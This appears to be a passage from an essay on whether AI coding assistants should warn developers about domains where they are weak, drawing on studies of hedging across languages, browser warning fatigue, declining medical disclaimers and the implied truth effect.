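Hedges may influence users less in languages where hedging is common. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people hard geography questions in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more often, and the researchers suggest that people therefore discount the hedges.

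The same people answered in both languages, so a difference between the two countries' users can't explain the result. If an assistant hedges most of its access-control answers, developers might come to read "I think this is secure" as the way it talks about access control. This inference extends a result about languages to topics. Rathi and colleagues expect the topic to matter too but did not test it.

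*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often users dismissed browser security warnings and continued to the site, using more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during everyday browsing.

| Type of warning | Dismissed in Firefox | Dismissed in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

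Most people heeded warnings about malicious software and phishing, which were almost never false alarms. They far more often dismissed certificate warnings, which frequently appear because a harmless site is misconfigured. This suggests people can learn which warnings deserve attention. Users might trust a notice for longer on a domain where 85% of answers are flawed than on one where 13% are.

How often a warning appears may also matter. The most common certificate problem accounted for 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users dismissed 82% of those. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users dismissed 57% of those. Fatigue could explain the higher dismissal rate for the more common warning, but so could differences between the problems. Chrome repeated its certificate warning on every visit, whereas Firefox could remember a user's decision, so the two browsers' rates are not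 directly comparable.

Developers may be more likely than other people to ignore security warnings. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, dismissed 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users dismissed 9%, though the pattern did not hold for every warning. A chat assistant's warning is also easier to ignore than a browser's. A browser warning covers the page and forces a decision, but a developer can scroll past a sentence above some code.

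CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advise designers to limit how many warnings people see. That advice favours one notice in an agent's final summary over identical notices above every function. Answer-level hedges have an advantage if they are rare, but an assistant that is unsure of most of its access-control code would repeat its warnings just as often.

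The browser data are also a reason to be cautious about short experiments. In earlier laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants dismissed a similar Firefox certificate warning, compared with 33% in real use. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them. The effects of hedges could differ as much between a paid online experiment and work.

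### Medical disclaimers

Chatbots have had something like domain notices in medicine, but most of those notices have disappeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5, the only 2022 model tested, to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

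The rate of disclaimers varied greatly by subject. GPT-3.5 included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, even though a wrong answer about combining two medicines can be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues suspect that companies concentrated on emotionally sensitive subjects. They did not measure the accuracy of these answers, so it is unclear whether the disclaimers appeared where mistakes were most likely.

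*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a larger and more recent test, found that hedging also depends on who is asking. It covers 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Overall, 11% included a disclaimer and 85% recommended consulting a professional. When the question came from a patient or carer, 95% of answers recommended a professional and 14% included a disclaimer, compared with 66% and 6% when it came from a clinician. The two tests used different questions and ways of counting, so the 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have returned since 2025.

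An assistant may reasonably tell a psychiatrist less often to consult a professional. Doing the same in security would be risky, because the assistant might drop its notices for anyone who sounds like an experienced developer, and the professionals in the Copilot experiment made serious mistakes too.

These studies counted disclaimers but did not observe how people reacted to them. They do show that a model's warnings can change between versions without announcement. If an update removes a notice that a developer is used to seeing on access-control code, the developer may assume that the assistant has improved. A company that uses domain notices should therefore explain why it has removed one.

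### What people infer from an answer without a warning

A notice about access control could also change how developers treat the assistant's cryptographic code. When some items carry a warning, people may assume the items without one are safe. Researchers who study misinformation call this the implied truth effect.

Several of the programmers who saw highlighted code said they had assumed unmarked code was correct. "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted," one said. Cabrera and colleagues saw a similar tendency with items that had no notice.

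An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues is more reassuring, because its results show no clear sign of an implied truth effect. When the tool highlighted likely edits, programmers left 87% of the unmarked code unchanged. When it highlighted nothing, they left 79% of all code unchanged, but that figure includes the code that most needed editing. Excluding that code raises the figure to about 87%, by a rough calculation from the published averages.

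Kim and colleagues found similar results. People who saw hedges on some answers were no more likely to accept the AI's unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge. They accepted slightly more of the unhedged right answers, which is harmless.

Neither experiment rules out the problem for domain notices. Random hedges gave participants no reason to think the AI had assessed the answers without hedges. But "I make more mistakes with access control than with cryptography" compares the two domains, so a developer could take it as an endorsement of an encryption function whose key is in the source code. A notice that only tells the developer what to check avoids this comparison.

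The implied truth effect is a serious objection to notices about small differences between domains, but a weaker one to notices about large differences. Suppose an assistant gives equal numbers of answers in two domains, with failure rates of 13% and 85%, and a notice leads developers to check an extra 10% of the answers in the weak domain. Developers would check fewer flawed answers overall only if checking in the strong domain fell by more than about 65 percentage points. If the failure rates were 40% and 50%, a fall of more than 12.5 points would be enough.

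None of these experiments varied hedges by security domain. A direct test would give developers working code from one domain where the assistant is strong and one where it is weak, show some of them notices on only the code from the weak domain, and count the flaws they shipped in both. The test would need to last long enough for the notices to become routine. If each developer judged one flawed function, detecting a fall in acceptance from 67% to 57% would take roughly 370 developers per group, far more than the 30 in the experiment on highlighted code.
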